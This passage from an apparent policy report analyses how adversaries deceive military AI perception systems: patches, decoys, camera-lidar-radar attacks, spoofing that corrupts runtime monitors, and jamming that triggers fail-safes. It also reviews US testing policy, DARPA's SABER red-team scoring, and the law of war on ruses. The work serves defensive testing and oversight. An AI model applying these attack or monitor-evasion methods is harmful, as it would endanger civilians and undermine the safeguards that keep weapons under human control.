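Here s is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Q is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable stays below Q(0.99) 99% of the time. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

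If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Q(pA) = 2.326 and Q(pB) = −2.326, which gives

R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16

The proof works because the attacker's change shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new sets of possible copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In this example, a change of size 0.5 could lower the winning label's share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of size 1 could lower it to 63%. At 1.16 the share could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

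The guarantee holds against every attack method, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it covers only small changes. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 points each on the 255-point scale. Stronger noise increases R if the vote stays equally decisive, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The table shows the 2019 results on ImageNet.

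| Size of change | Pictures with a correct, guaranteed label | Correct labels on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The system can't calculate pA exactly, so it estimates pA from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, it would need 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Doing this for every frame of an ordinary video would take about 20,000 classifications a second, which is a lot for a small drone.

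A patch easily exceeds the guaranteed radius. If a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each by half the full range, the size of the change is √2,500 × 0.5 = 25, more than 20 times the radius in the example.

The guarantee doesn't cover decoys. It ensures only that the label will stay the same when someone slightly alters the picture, even if that label is wrong. If the model mistakes a plywood tank for a real one, smoothing can guarantee that it will keep making the same mistake. Attackers can also exploit this with altered images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which was designed to defeat such guarantees. It makes changes that are larger than the guaranteed radius but still hard to notice, so that the wrong label comes with a valid guarantee.

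### Unlike sensors and varied models

A system can compare sensors that work in different ways, such as a camera and radar. This helps if the attacker can't deceive them all at once, but the rule for combining them also matters. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of hiding a real object from each of two sensors and a 30% chance of making each detect a false one, and the sensors err independently. If the system reports an object when either sensor detects one, the attacker has a 9% chance of hiding a real object and a 51% chance of causing a false detection. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the chances are 51% and 9%.

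| Rule | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of showing a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | 9% | 51% |
| Report an object only if both detect it | 51% | 9% |

Neither rule protects against both kinds of deception. A self-driving car might use the first to avoid collisions, while a weapon might use the second to avoid firing at decoys. The opponent can often work out from a system's purpose which rule it uses.

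The sensors' errors may not be independent, either. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a traffic cone whose altered shape misled both camera and lidar. When they had full knowledge of the target software, their objects went undetected more than 90% of the time in tests on recorded drives. In simulation, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. They also printed an object and tested it with real sensors at miniature scale, where it evaded detection by both at 85–90% of positions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack that used one object against camera, lidar and radar together.

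An attacker can sometimes defeat a system that combines sensors by deceiving only one of them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid a car from a system that uses lidar and a camera by adding a few false lidar points above the car, without changing the camera data. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports an attack that used false lidar signals to defeat all eight perception programs tested, including some that used a camera as well. The attacker placed the false points in line with a real object, so the lidar and camera data appeared consistent.

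Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found that attacking one sensor can be enough when a system relies mainly on that sensor. They attacked the camera and radar separately in five systems that combine the two. Strong blur in the camera images cut the accuracy score of both object-detection systems by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. In one system that estimates distance, the blur made the average error five times as large, while removing radar points hardly affected it. These systems use radar mostly to refine results from the camera, so the radar can't compensate when the camera images are badly degraded. The true effect of blur on detection may be larger, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images.

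Attackers can also target the software that combines sensor data. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed had tested attacks on it. In a simulation, they used an infrared laser and false lidar signals together to make the system accept a phantom object. There may therefore be fewer published attacks on combined systems partly because researchers have studied them less. RAND still recommended combining sensors, which usually means that an attack takes more resources. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system should estimate each sensor's current reliability, check whether the sensors agree, and rely less on any that seems compromised.

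Using several different models also helps less when they miss the same attacks. If three models each miss 10% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three when their errors are independent, but one in ten does when their errors are identical. The transferred attacks described earlier show that models often share errors. Training on separate data left every model weaker in RAND's test, and using a different type of network didn't remove the cyclic weakness in Go. Testers therefore have to measure how often the models fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for language models, using attackers who know the defences.

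### Monitors and simple controllers

A designer can also limit what the main software can do, accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. A separate program, called a runtime monitor, checks each proposed action against fixed limits. If the action would break a limit, the monitor hands control to a much simpler program that engineers can test thoroughly.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at 20 metres a second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and needs half a second to switch controllers. It travels 10 metres during the switch and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so the monitor must intervene at least 60 metres from the boundary.

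The monitor protects the system in the same way whether an adversarial patch, a poisoned model or an ordinary programming error caused the bad decision. It doesn't need to detect the attack or rely on the main model's confidence.

But the monitor does need an accurate position for the drone. In the earlier spoofing example, a slow drift put the drone's estimated position 58 metres off after a minute, which would use up nearly all of the 60-metre margin. The monitor therefore needs measurements that the same attack can't corrupt, or a much larger margin. The Defense Science Board wanted autonomous systems to detect jammed communications, false GPS signals and conditions outside their design limits, but a careful spoofer is difficult to detect.

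A monitor can also enforce only limits that engineers can define. It can keep a weapon inside an area, limit its speed or stop it from firing after a certain time, but it can't detect that a tank inside that area is a plywood decoy.

### When the fail-safe becomes the target

A fail-safe gives the attacker a second way to win, as the Board's 2016 warning about return-to-base modes suggests. Even if it is very difficult to make a drone attack the wrong target, an attacker may need only a jammer to make it abandon its mission.

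Every response to a lost radio link gives an opponent something to exploit.

| The drone's response | What the opponent can gain by jamming |
|---|---|
| Returns to base | Ends the mission, and may learn where the base is |
| Lands immediately | May capture the drone |
| Hovers and waits | Gets a stationary target, or waits for the battery to run out |
| Continues alone | Stops the pilot from correcting a mistake |

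The right choice is the one that would do the least harm. A drone carrying supplies can return and try again. The owner of an armed drone near civilians may have to accept many aborted missions, because continuing without a pilot could be much worse.

Designers can make the fail-safe harder to trigger. Suppose a jammer blocks both the radio link and satellite navigation across a zone 5 km wide. A drone flying at 25 metres a second can cross the zone in 200 seconds, so designers might have it wait that long before turning back. With the inertial sensor error used earlier, its estimated position would be 200 metres off by then. That may be acceptable over open country but not near a border or an airport. The opponent can respond by adding more jammers.

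Emergency braking in cars has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues considered whether a separate braking system would save a car that failed to detect their altered cone. They cited a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes, and noted that even a car that stops in time may be hit from behind. If an attacker only wants to stop the car, successful braking achieves that goal.

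Owners should therefore test how easily an opponent can trigger the fail-safe, as well as whether it works.

### Fast updating

An owner who can't prevent every attack can try to recover quickly. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues compared this to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly found ways to defeat the other's equipment. The side that was quicker to notice a failure, withdraw the defeated equipment and replace it had the advantage.

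They estimated that developing a fix for an AI system would take days to weeks. Installing new software would take hours, but training people to work differently would take weeks.

If an army takes 20 days to notice an attack, five to develop a fix and one to install it, the enemy can use the attack for 26 days. Halving the development time cuts this to 23.5 days, while halving the time to notice cuts it to 16. An army may therefore gain more from checking recorded images and investigating odd failures than from developing fixes faster.

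The Defense Science Board recommended building software in separate modules, so that engineers could replace one without retesting the whole system. This would speed up repairs, but the changed module would still need testing against adaptive attacks, because the repair may block only the exact attack the enemy used, as happened with the early repairs to KataGo. Letting the system update itself would be faster still, but would expose it to the mis-training described earlier.

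### What each defence assumes about the attacker

| Defence | Assumption about the attacker | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the gradient | Uses only standard attack programs | An attack designed for that defence |
| Adversarial training | Makes only the kinds of change used in training | A larger or different change, and some permitted ones |
| Randomised smoothing | Keeps the change smaller than R | A patch or a decoy |
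| Unlike sensors | Can't deceive enough of the sensors at once | An object that deceives several, or an attack on the dominant one |
| Varied models | Can't find an error that the models share | An attack that transfers between them |
| Monitor and simple controller | Can't corrupt the monitor's data, and gains little from the safe mode | False position signals, or deliberate triggering of the safe mode |
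| Fast updating | Takes longer to find a new attack than the owner takes to repair the last one | An attack that nobody notices |

Randomised smoothing has the strongest mathematical support, but it assumes that the attacker's changes to the input stay within a size limit. That assumption is one of the easiest for a physical attacker to break, because a bigger sticker costs almost nothing. Deceiving both a camera and a radar usually takes more materials, more knowledge or both, so combining different types of sensor is probably more useful in the field, even though nobody can prove that it will work.

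Almost any armed or fast-moving system should have a monitor, because monitors limit harm from attacks that nobody has foreseen. They are most useful when the owner can accept the safe action, such as holding fire. They help much less when the opponent wants the system to stop.

Combining defences works best when they depend on different assumptions. Adversarial training and smoothing both protect against small changes to an image, so a plywood tank can fool a system that uses both. Adding radar would force the opponent to imitate a tank's echo as well as its shape. Russia already fakes radar echoes for its decoy drones with a cheap reflecting lens.

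## What should a defence ministry specify and test before fielding?

No technical defence stops every attack, so a ministry has to decide which attacks a weapon must withstand and then have testers try them. Since 2012, American policy has required autonomous weapons to work against adaptive opponents. But the policy doesn't set a pass mark, and in 2025 the Pentagon sharply cut the independent office that oversees the tests.

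### Directive 3000.09

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to undergo realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

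The Department of Defense's original 2012 wording was firmer. It required testing to "ensure" that the weapons worked against adaptive adversaries, and it didn't limit the countermeasures. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee success against every opponent. But the new directive doesn't define how much confidence is enough. Officials also have to judge which countermeasures are realistic, and a planner might well have left out somersaults before the marines' test that Scharre describes.

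The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It treats minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects the operators didn't intend to target, while still meeting mission objectives. A weapon that never fires would therefore not comply. The directive sets no acceptable rate for unintended engagements or failed missions.

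Several of its other rules suit a contest with an adaptive opponent. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's software using new data. The armed services must watch fielded weapons for changes that call for more testing. Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

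That last rule works only if someone notices the new countermeasure, which is difficult when the countermeasure hides targets. Senior reviews may also be too slow for a war in which tactics change every week, although the word "substantially" presumably exempts small changes.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, if they fire only at equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent. Exempt weapons still need testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of orders could turn them into autonomous weapons without any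 change to the machine.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines or cyberspace capabilities, so a reconnaissance drone that mistakes a bus for a launcher doesn't have to meet its standard, even if another weapon then fires on the bus. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials apply the rules to covered weapons, because the Pentagon has revealed little about its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

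### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. No updated version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. That definition doesn't distinguish between chance circumstances and those an opponent picks. If the update adopted it in place of the phrase about adaptive adversaries, a weapon could meet the standard by coping with rain, dust and darkness. Elsewhere, the memorandum does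 list adversarial attacks among the incidents agencies must be able to detect and recover from. It also ordered officials to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days and to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update would compress testing. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he asked, among other things, whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing rights abroad. Such efforts would be a form of the counter-autonomy that the Defense Science Board described, in which an enemy neutralises a system by making it too risky to use. An ally might close an airfield after a single strike on its citizens, so one successful deception could prevent the US from using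 weapons that still worked.

Congress may set its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel approved detailed requirements in summer 2026, while the House version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its directive. The legislation's prospects were uncertain.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI covers all the ministry's AI systems, including unarmed ones, so it would apply to the reconnaissance drone that the American directive leaves out. Its principle on reliability calls for sound cyber security and regular testing, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The principle doesn't mention an opponent who adapts, so the American wording gives testers a clearer reason to attack the system.

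### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A weapon that completes 3,000 trials without a failure appears very reliable. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^3000

A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and a system with a higher failure rate is even less likely to do so. If testers see no failures in 3,000 such trials, they can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.

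This limit applies only if conditions in service arise in the same way as those in the test. Suppose a reflective sheet over a vehicle's engine makes the weapon fail every time, and something similar appears by chance in one trial in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 trials will include it. An opponent who discovers the weakness can put a sheet on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from 0.01% to 100%.

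Testers can divide their trials among different conditions instead of drawing them at random, but they then learn less about each one.

| Conditions tested | Trials in each | Highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One random mix | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence for one condition only. Limits that held for all the conditions at once with the same confidence would be higher. An opponent will look for the worst condition on the list, or for one that isn't on it.

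Cost also limits live testing. At $500,000 a missile, 3,000 live shots would cost $1.5 billion, and a software update that changes the missile's behaviour would make many of the results out of date. Simulation is much cheaper, but a simulator includes an unusual object, such as a cardboard box, only if someone thought to add it.

A guided search uses trials more efficiently than random testing, as the experiment with the simulated humanoid showed. A ministry can use random trials to measure how often the weapon fails in ordinary use, and a red team to find out whether people with a certain budget, amount of time and knowledge of the weapon defeat it. The red team's result is closer to what a commander needs to know about an enemy, though it isn't a probability.

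### Red teams and the ladder

In 2016 the Defense Science Board called for red teams at every stage of a system's development. It also described a "ladder" in which the red team defeats the first version, the designers repair it, the red team attacks the repaired version, and so on.

A ministry can judge from the ladder whether another round is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an army needed 26 days to notice an attack, repair the software and install the repair. If the enemy then needs D days to find a new attack, the share of time during which the enemy has a working attack is

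26 / (26 + D)

If the red team needs two days to defeat the first version, 15 for the second and 90 for the third, an equally capable enemy could defeat them for 93%, 63% and 22% of their service lives. The third version can still fail, but it would hold out against that enemy most of the time. A more capable enemy, or one who keeps several attacks in reserve, would do more damage.

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining can make a system look more robust than it is. After nine such rounds, the Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to a separately trained attacker. A ministry should therefore reserve a second red team to attack only the finished version.

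In 2020, the Board's task force on counter-autonomy also called for independent leadership of counter-autonomy and for resilience testing, which measures how well a system keeps working under attack and how quickly it recovers.

The department has adopted parts of this advice. The 2023 directive's test of rapid reprogramming covers the advice on repair. The directive also requires repeated cyber testing under a separate instruction, but it doesn't itself require a red team to attack a weapon's perception or decisions. In March 2025, nearly nine years after the Board's report, DARPA judged that red teaming of AI in operational conditions did not exist. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, added that the department had no guidelines for certifying such teams and no testing ground for them.

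There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has an independent leader for counter-autonomy. Its recent reorganisations have concentrated on getting more drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

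The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems, make adaptation routine and win "the cost exchange". The mission does not explicitly include defeating enemy autonomy or protecting American systems from counter-autonomy, though adaptation could cover both. Assigning the command these tasks would not make the work independent, because commanders whose success depends on fielding many drones quickly have little reason to fund a red team that may stop them from doing so.

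### The testing office after the 2025 cuts

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Not all of those posts were filled, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45 positions.

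The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. The loss of expertise is more worrying. Staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some remaining staff had more work than they could handle. The department also closed a directorate for emerging technologies, although it opened new units for cyber and space.

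Weapons on fast acquisition routes get the least independent attention. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes on one such route. The directive still requires testing for the other 95 or so if they involve autonomous weapons, but the service that wants the weapon may end up judging its own tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it didn't identify a case where this had happened.

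Hegseth argued that the office performed redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Speed matters against an adaptive enemy. Russian jamming ruined Excalibur's accuracy within months, and a weapon that spends five years in testing may meet an opponent unlike the one its testers imagined. But fielding a weapon early and fixing it later works only if someone records its failures, investigates them and tests the fixes, and those tasks need many of the same specialists.

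A separate GAO review recommended involving testers from the start, when officials plan how to buy a weapon, and testing in repeated rounds with feedback from users. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. Early involvement would especially help a red team, because designers can still change the sensors or the fail-safe at that stage.

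The department has also been slow to develop its standards for robust AI. The directive takes its definition of robust AI from the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for the work by February.

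### SABER's two exercises

DARPA set up the SABER programme to create a model red team for military AI. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly tested their attacks in simulations or under carefully controlled conditions, so fielded systems may have serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for, or many published attacks may fail in the field, as RAND's patches did above 100 feet.

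The red team may combine physical objects, calculated attacks on AI, network intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian identifies eight points at which an attacker could interfere, from staging scenes that later poison the training data to placing a patch in front of a deployed camera. The programme covers only effects on the AI, so it includes a false signal that causes the navigation software to make a mistake but excludes jamming that just cuts a radio link. A ministry would therefore have to test ordinary jamming separately.

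The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain to a goal. Its owners try to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to lower it by interfering with the vehicle's perception. The vehicle may carry cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and GPS. The second exercise uses a rotary-wing drone that must finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after electronic warfare has cut its link to the pilot. It relies on an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. The red team tries to make the mission fail.

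Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Between experiments, the red team can add new tools and learn from its mistakes. DARPA eventually wants an AI agent that can read a description of a system and recommend which attacks to try.

The programme's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools will assess systems better than one without them. The published plan compares each experiment with the first one in the same exercise, so any improvement might come from practice against that vehicle rather than from the tools. A second team with the same practice but older tools would make the comparison fairer. DARPA expects the lessons to apply to new systems because the vehicle and the drone differ so much in movement and sensors, but two systems are a small sample.

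DARPA's programme page gives no results. The two-year plan leaves compiling them to the end and includes classified work, so the public may never see the most useful findings.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the share of the system's performance remaining under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c set how much each factor matters and add up to 1. R rises when an attack leaves less performance, takes less time or costs less. DARPA wants R to rise above its starting value by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

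In the following illustration, a is 0.5 and b and c are 0.25 each. The vehicle averages 20 km/h when nobody attacks it.

| | Speed under attack | P | T | C | aP + bT + cC | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 km/h | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Fourth, with a stronger attack | 8 km/h | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Fourth, with a quicker and cheaper attack | 16 km/h | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

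Both versions of the fourth experiment reach the 40% target. In one, the vehicle loses 60% of its speed, and in the other it loses no more than it did at the start. A commander would want to know which had happened, but couldn't tell from R alone.

DARPA's slides also propose 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk. In the table's second-last column, 1/R falls from 0.70 to 0.50 as the attacks improve. A measure of risk should rise, because a vehicle that an enemy can stop more easily is in greater danger. It would make more sense to use R as the measure of risk and 1/R as a rough measure of security.

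Even R would be a poor measure of risk. It rises when the red team improves, even if the vehicle hasn't changed. It leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how much harm would follow. Average speed also misses some of the worst outcomes. An attack that made the vehicle mistake a ditch for a road, or fail to detect a person, might hardly slow it down until it crashed.

Another problem with the drone exercise is that its slides define P as performance under attack divided by performance without attack, but their table uses the mission failure rate as performance under attack. Suppose the drone succeeds 80% of the time without interference, 60% under a weak attack and 20% under a strong one. By the definition, P falls from 0.75 to 0.25 as the attack gets stronger. With the failure rates of 40% and 80% as performance under attack, P rises from 0.5 to 1, so the red team would score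 lower for the stronger attack. DARPA can easily correct this by using the success rate in both places.

The three quantities are still worth measuring, but a ministry would learn more by reporting them separately to its commanders, along with a count of dangerous failures, than by combining them into one score.

### Requirements that a red team can test

A requirement should state what the attackers have, what the weapon must still achieve and what it must never do, because a requirement to be "robust" gives a red team nothing definite to test. The table shows an example for an imaginary armed drone. Its figures are illustrative, and a real ministry would base its own on intelligence about its likely enemies.

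| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attackers' knowledge | They have two intact drones and 30 days to study them |
| Attackers' means | They can spend $50,000 on nets, dummies, jammers or anything else |
| Mission | At least 60% of missions succeed under attack, compared with 80% without |
| Dangerous failures | The drone never fires outside its permitted area in any test |
| Fail-safe | Attackers can trigger it in no more than 20% of missions |
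| Recovery | The owner detects a new deception and installs a repair within 14 days |
| Retesting | A red team attacks again after major software changes and when the enemy adopts a new countermeasure |

The attackers start with intact drones because a real enemy will probably capture some. The budget covers crude methods as well as calculated ones. The limit on the fail-safe stops a contractor from meeting the safety requirement with a drone that returns to base at the first sign of interference.

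The ministry also has to decide the number of trials before the test. In 50 independent missions under attack, the drone would need at least 37 successes to show with 95% confidence that its success rate against that red team is above 60%. Thirty successes, exactly 60%, would fall well short. If a contractor objects that the true rate could be higher than the test suggests, more trials can settle the question.

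A test of recovery must surprise the drone's owners. The red team could introduce a new decoy during an exercise without warning them, then measure how long they take to notice it. If the owners know that a deception is coming, the test leaves out noticing the problem unprompted, which may be the slowest step.

### Lawful ruses and forbidden perfidy

A ministry that tests its weapons against decoys is copying a tactic its enemies may lawfully use. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A plywood tank is a ruse whether it deceives a pilot or a program, and the false radio call near Pokrovsk is also a ruse.

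The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with intent to betray that trust. The usual example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts the older rule against killing or wounding the enemy treacherously.

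| Act | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Soldiers set up a dummy launcher in an empty field | Lawful ruse |
| Soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry | Unlawful misuse of the emblem, even if nobody attacks from the lorry |
| Soldiers pretend to surrender so that a drone holds its fire, then kill the drone's crew | Perfidy |
| Soldiers use a meaningless-looking pattern to make a drone label their gun truck an ambulance, then kill the drone's crew | Unsettled |

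The last case is difficult because the treaty refers to an enemy's trust, and a classifier doesn't trust anyone. The pattern displays no protected sign, and a person looking at the truck would see a truck. On this reading, the soldiers have only exploited a software error. The opposing argument is that the designers trained the drone to spare ambulances because the law requires it, and the soldiers abused that compliance. If such attacks became common, armies would be tempted to remove the protection from their software, and real ambulances would be at greater risk. The second argument fits the rule's purpose better, though the first is closer to its wording.

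Hiding alone wouldn't breach the treaty's ban on perfidy in either case, because the ban applies only if someone is killed, injured or captured as a result.

### Who answers for a deceived weapon

If a deceived weapon hits civilians, the state that used it doesn't escape its obligations by blaming the deception. The protocol makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and a violation by one side doesn't release the other from its duties towards civilians. Under the protocol, those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

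Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a conviction for attacking civilians generally requires intent or knowledge. A commander who honestly believed that the weapon had found a launcher may therefore be innocent. The operator may have had no link to the drone, and the programmer may have left the company years before.

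The deceiver may also be responsible. Someone who disguises a bus full of civilians as a military vehicle so that an enemy weapon will destroy it is using that weapon to attack them. Placing a decoy near occupied houses is less extreme. Using a decoy is lawful in itself, but armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and attracting fire to a village is hard to reconcile with that duty.

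Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and it requires lawyers to review the weapon before fielding. Neither requirement settles how to divide the blame if an adversary deceives the weapon. Test records could greatly affect that division. If a red team had shown that a weapon mistook buses with roof racks for launchers, a commander who knew this and sent the weapon over a busy road could hardly claim that the mistake was unforeseeable. If officials had kept the result from the commander, more of the blame would fall on those officials. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so it is uncertain how far responsibility would extend to officials who approved a weapon without testing whether it could be deceived.
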